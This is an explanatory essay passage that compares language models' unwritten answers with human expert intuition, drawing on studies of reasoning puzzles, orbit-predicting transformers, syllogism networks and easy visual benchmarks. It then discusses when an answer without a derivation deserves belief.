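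Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement. ChatGPT-4's score fell only from 95% to 88% when it was told to give the shortest possible answer, and ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well without written reasoning as with it. The older GPT-3 also improved when it first saw solved puzzles of the same type, going from 0% to 78% on bat-and-ball puzzles after 30 examples. This supports the analogy with intuition, since experts' first answers also improve with practice.

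In an earlier version of the study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), GPT-3 seems to have subtracted whether or not the question called for it. In one puzzle, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the food processor costs $40 more than the rice cooker. GPT-3 subtracted 40 from 200 and answered $160 for the rice cooker, but the right answer is $80. When the words "more than" were removed from such puzzles, so that subtraction gave the right answer, GPT-3 got them all right.

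People make much the same substitution, so this explanation doesn't count against the analogy. Hagendorff and Fabi still think that intuitions "obviously never occur as a mechanism" inside the models. Their experiments can't settle this, because the experiments measured only the models' answers. If intuition requires a conscious impression that something is true, puzzle scores can't show that a model has it.

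Other tests found less resemblance to people. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (2024) reports that most of the models' wrong answers didn't come from a known human bias. GPT-3.5, the model with the most human-like errors, made them in only 21.7% of cases. Language models are trained on a great deal of text by people who made these mistakes, so they could reproduce some of them without the process that causes them in people.

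Language models still make some human-like errors. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models showed signs of availability bias, the tendency to judge something common because examples come easily to mind. But they were better than people at choosing the evidence that would test an if-then rule, except for ChatGPT in Russian.

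### What a forward pass can learn

Hagendorff and colleagues assumed that a model that writes no steps must be using something like System 1, because it cannot deliberate internally. Later research on hidden steps makes this doubtful. A small network can add on a 113-hour clock by exact trigonometry, and a chess network can use information about a later move to choose the current one. Both processes are fast, learned and unwritten, but the clock network does more than recognise a stored pattern, and the chess network probably does too.

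An accurate answer doesn't reveal the process behind it, as a study of planetary orbits shows. Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, which also applies to tides and falling objects:

F = G m₁m₂ / r².

The force F grows with the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and shrinks with the square of the distance r between them. G is a constant. At twice the distance, the force is a quarter as strong.

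In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it further on some examples of the forces on planets to predict the rest. This should have been easy if the network had already learned Newton's law.

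The transformer predicted the forces poorly. Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for formulas that fitted its predictions, and it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the masses and relative positions directly. The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had learned separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

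*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could hardly calculate a force.

Liu's team gave the network ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions it could use. Newton's method needs only two. If a planet felt no force, it would repeat its last step, and gravity changes that step slightly:

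next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A planet's acceleration depends on its current distance from the sun. A network that has 100 of the planet's past positions can predict its path without calculating the acceleration, by fitting an ellipse to those positions and continuing the curve.

| Past positions available | How accurately a probe could read the force (R²) | How accurately a probe could read the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
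|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The same type of network can therefore resemble Kepler, who fitted ellipses to orbits, or Newton, who explained those ellipses with a law of gravity, depending on how much history it receives. The networks given longer histories fitted ellipses, and they also made better long-range predictions because fitting many points evens out small errors. Rewarding only accuracy would have favoured fitting an ellipse over using Newton's law.

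Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they can't be sure that the networks rely on this information. They expect the force-based version to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they haven't tested this.

### Whether written reasoning is deliberation

The analogy's last step treats written reasoning as the machine's version of deliberation. A simpler test of the division between intuition and deliberation is to build a network with a separate part for each.

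In *AI Mental Models*, Anthony (2026) did this for syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two statements. From "some artists are bakers" and "all bakers are chemists", it follows that some artists are chemists. If only some bakers are chemists, nothing follows, though the same conclusion may be tempting. Earlier studies had recorded how often people chose each of nine responses, including "no valid conclusion", for the 64 standard pairs of statements.

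Anthony's network has a tiny "intuition" path and a larger "deliberation" path that combines five internal states. Each path reads the statements separately and predicts the percentage of people who choose each response. On syllogisms left out of training, the intuition path's predictions correlated with people's responses at 0.73 and the deliberation path's at 0.82. The deliberation path improved most on the intuition path's predictions for the response "no valid conclusion", which people might reach by looking for counterexamples.

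The deliberation path has 470 adjustable numbers and the intuition path only 165, so some advantage for the deliberation path is unsurprising. Size can't be the whole explanation, because an ordinary network with 2,505 adjustable numbers reached only 0.71, although the difference between that network and the deliberation path could be due to chance. Both paths learned to predict people's answers, including their mistakes, so a path can score higher without being more logical. The deliberation path produces its answer in a single pass, without building one possibility after another or searching for counterexamples. Anthony accepts this and uses "intuition" and "deliberation" as labels for parts of the design. The experiment shows that dividing a network can help, but not that either part works like human intuition or deliberation.

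Large language models write out their steps, and this helps much more with some tasks than with others. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four similar versions, and a model got full credit for a group only if it answered every version correctly four times.

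| Gemini 4 Carbon | Little reasoning | Much reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and following procedures | 55.1% | 97.5% |
| Vision | 66.8% | 69.9% |

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position or direction (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning probably helps so little because it starts from what the model has already taken from the picture. For example, if the model has detected only five of the six keys on a ring, reasoning about those five won't reveal the sixth.

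People and models also differ in which tasks they do well. People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and procedures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. If a forward pass were much like human intuition, one might expect vision to be among a model's strengths, because people recognise objects almost without effort.

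This comparison has limits. People typically spent about a minute on each vision question, so they weren't answering at a glance. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, which makes the models' weaknesses look more common than they are in everyday use. Even so, the five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, while individual people got 91% of the original questions right.

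About 8% of the wrong answers involved a familiar question with a changed detail. For example, a model might give the textbook answer to a riddle that had been reworded to have a different solution. These errors are the closest recent equivalent of GPT-3's mistakes, and even models that could reason in writing made them.

Other recent evidence shows a model writing down rules for itself. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) describes how Astra recorded what it learned in a compact notation of its own. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Others list which control moves which object and what order to use the controls in. On 96% of levels, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level.

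In a setup that let it run code, Astra also built tools for individual games, so "intuitive" describes only part of its play. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Generating a rule and then testing it resembles the way Klein's fire commanders imagine carrying out a plan before they act. Dreyfus's own account also predicts that a player in an unfamiliar game will start with explicit rules.

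Astra's notes leave out some of the thinking it used, or record it in a form that is harder to use. Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, but reached 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved internal reasoning that outsiders can't read.

### When an answer without a derivation deserves belief

According to Kahneman and Klein, an expert's intuition can be trusted if the situation provides valid cues and the expert has had enough practice with good feedback. Both conditions also apply to a trained network, but a user has to check whether they hold for the particular question.

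| Answer | Valid cues | Feedback in training | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess network's move in an ordinary game | Yes | Plentiful and accurate | Good |
| A Go program's move against an opponent trained to beat it | Yes | Mostly from games against itself | Weak |
| AlphaFold's shape for a protein with many known relatives | Yes | Laboratory structures | Good |
| AlphaFold 3's prediction for a badly damaged binding site | Yes, in the physics | Probably little on damaged sites | Weak |
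| The orbit network's next position | Yes | Millions of simulated solar systems | Good |
| The same network's force on a planet | Yes | Few examples of forces | Weak |
| Claude's estimate of the chance of a Riemann proof within 40 days | Unclear | Almost none | Weak |

The orbit network shows that feedback has to be about the question the user is asking. Practice at predicting positions didn't make it good at predicting forces. Likewise, training to predict text rewards a model for predicting what people are likely to write, even when it is false. GPT-3 fell for 72% of trick questions such as "Where do whales have their gills?", although it had the knowledge to spot the false premise. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that the training text contained few examples of people disputing a question because people seldom answer that way.

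In 1979, Alvin Goldman argued for reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The believer doesn't have to know how the process works, just as most people trust their memory without understanding the brain. In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied this idea to computer simulations too complex for anyone to follow. They argued that testing, expert knowledge and a history of success can justify trusting the results.

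Laurence BonJour argued that reliability alone does not justify a belief. In his example, Norman is a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the president is in New York, but from his own point of view this belief is no better than a random hunch. An AI that gives correct answers without any sign of how reliable they are may be in the same position. Users who have tested it on thousands of similar questions still have evidence for its next answer, even if the AI has none.

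How much evidence they have depends on the number of tests. Suppose a system answers n questions without a mistake. If its true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 correct answers in a row, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%, and after 3,000, about 0.1%. These limits apply only if the next question comes from the same range as the test questions.

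*Humanity's First Exam* includes four versions of a spatial puzzle that have the same logic and were checked by hand by the researchers. The 18 models answered correctly in 313 of 324 tries (97%) on three of the versions, but in only 30 of 108 (28%) on the fourth. Someone who had tested the models on the first three would have had good reason to expect success on the fourth, even though the models usually failed it.

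Philosophers call a related difficulty the generality problem. Every answer belongs to many categories, and a system's reliability differs between them. A predicted protein structure, for example, may be an AlphaFold prediction, a prediction from an alignment with few sequences, and a prediction for a viral protein. Reliabilism alone doesn't specify which category's track record should count.

Opacity makes this choice harder. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone who doesn't know all the parts that matter to the result. A user who knew that a network calculated orbits from Newton's law could predict that it would also work for an unusual planet, but a user who knows only that it has been right about ordinary planets has to guess how far its success extends.

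A belief can be justified even when the reasoning behind it is opaque. Nobody can understand the whole Riemann proof, but mathematicians can trust it because a computer has checked it. An answer that is easy to check, such as two factors of a large number, can also deserve belief without a derivation. The objection is strongest when nobody can check the answer directly and the question may lie outside the tested range.

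*Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (2025) found that people rated deliberation higher than intuition even when told how accurate the judgments were, though by a smaller margin than without that information. ChatGPT gave similar ratings. A strict reliabilist would see this preference as a mistake whenever the two methods are equally accurate. But a derivation also lets a user find the faulty step when the answer is wrong, and see which assumptions would have to change in a new case. These advantages depend on the written steps being the ones that produced the answer, which isn't always true of language models.

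### Four other descriptions

Researchers have other ways to describe what networks do, and each answers a different question.

| Description | Question it answers | Good example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised inference | When did the costly computation happen? | A chess network trained on a search program's evaluations | What the network learned |
| Stored heuristics | What does one pass contain? | Llama 3 8B's many rough rules for arithmetic | How the rules fit together, and where they fail |
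| Hidden algorithms | What does one pass contain? | Exact addition on a 113-hour clock | Whether large networks work this way in general |
| Strange intelligence | How do the machine's abilities compare with people's? | Models that do best where people do worst | Why the pattern arises |

Amortised inference is the most precise description of systems like chess networks, but it fits ordinary language models less well. A model that names the architect of the Sagrada Família may simply have learned that fact from text, in which case there was no earlier search whose computation could be spread over many questions.

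The idea of stored heuristics explains how a network can be right about what it practised and wrong about something closely related. Vafa and colleagues found another example in Othello, a board game played on 64 squares. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them further to reconstruct the board. The networks often got the board wrong, but the one they produced allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to have kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest.

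An exact hidden algorithm gives stronger grounds for trust than a collection of rough rules, because a mathematician can work out when it will succeed. The word "intuition" could cover either. However, researchers have fully worked out such algorithms mainly in small networks trained on one task. Large language models can mix rough and exact methods, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds two numbers.

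*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) defines intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments, and avoids comparing mechanisms with human intuition. They argue that there are so many goals and environments that no single scale can rank people, animals and machines without arbitrary choices. In their terms, how familiar or strange an intelligence is depends on how much it is like ours.

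An AI system can behave as people do without working the same way. GPT-3 answered the bat-and-ball puzzles much as people do. Haiku also gives the answer a person would for 36 + 59, which is 95, but it uses a method unlike a person's. People who compare AI to expert intuition often infer a similar mechanism from similar behaviour, without evidence about the mechanism itself.

The idea of strange intelligence also changes how to interpret a machine's odd mistakes. Changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. Some critics conclude that the classifier never learned the concept, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to research suggesting that it responds consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. They compare its mistakes to optical illusions, which don't lead anyone to deny that people are intelligent. By the same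 reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that a machine has the other abilities that people with high scores tend to have.

This is a useful warning against judging a system by one success or failure, but it gives little help in predicting the next one, because almost any uneven set of results counts as strange. Researchers can find a system's weak points only by testing it or examining how it works. Chilson and Schwitzgebel do predict that people will keep some advantages as long as their brains work differently from machines. The results on vision are consistent with this for now, though the best model in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra, earned full credit on about 90% of the vision groups.
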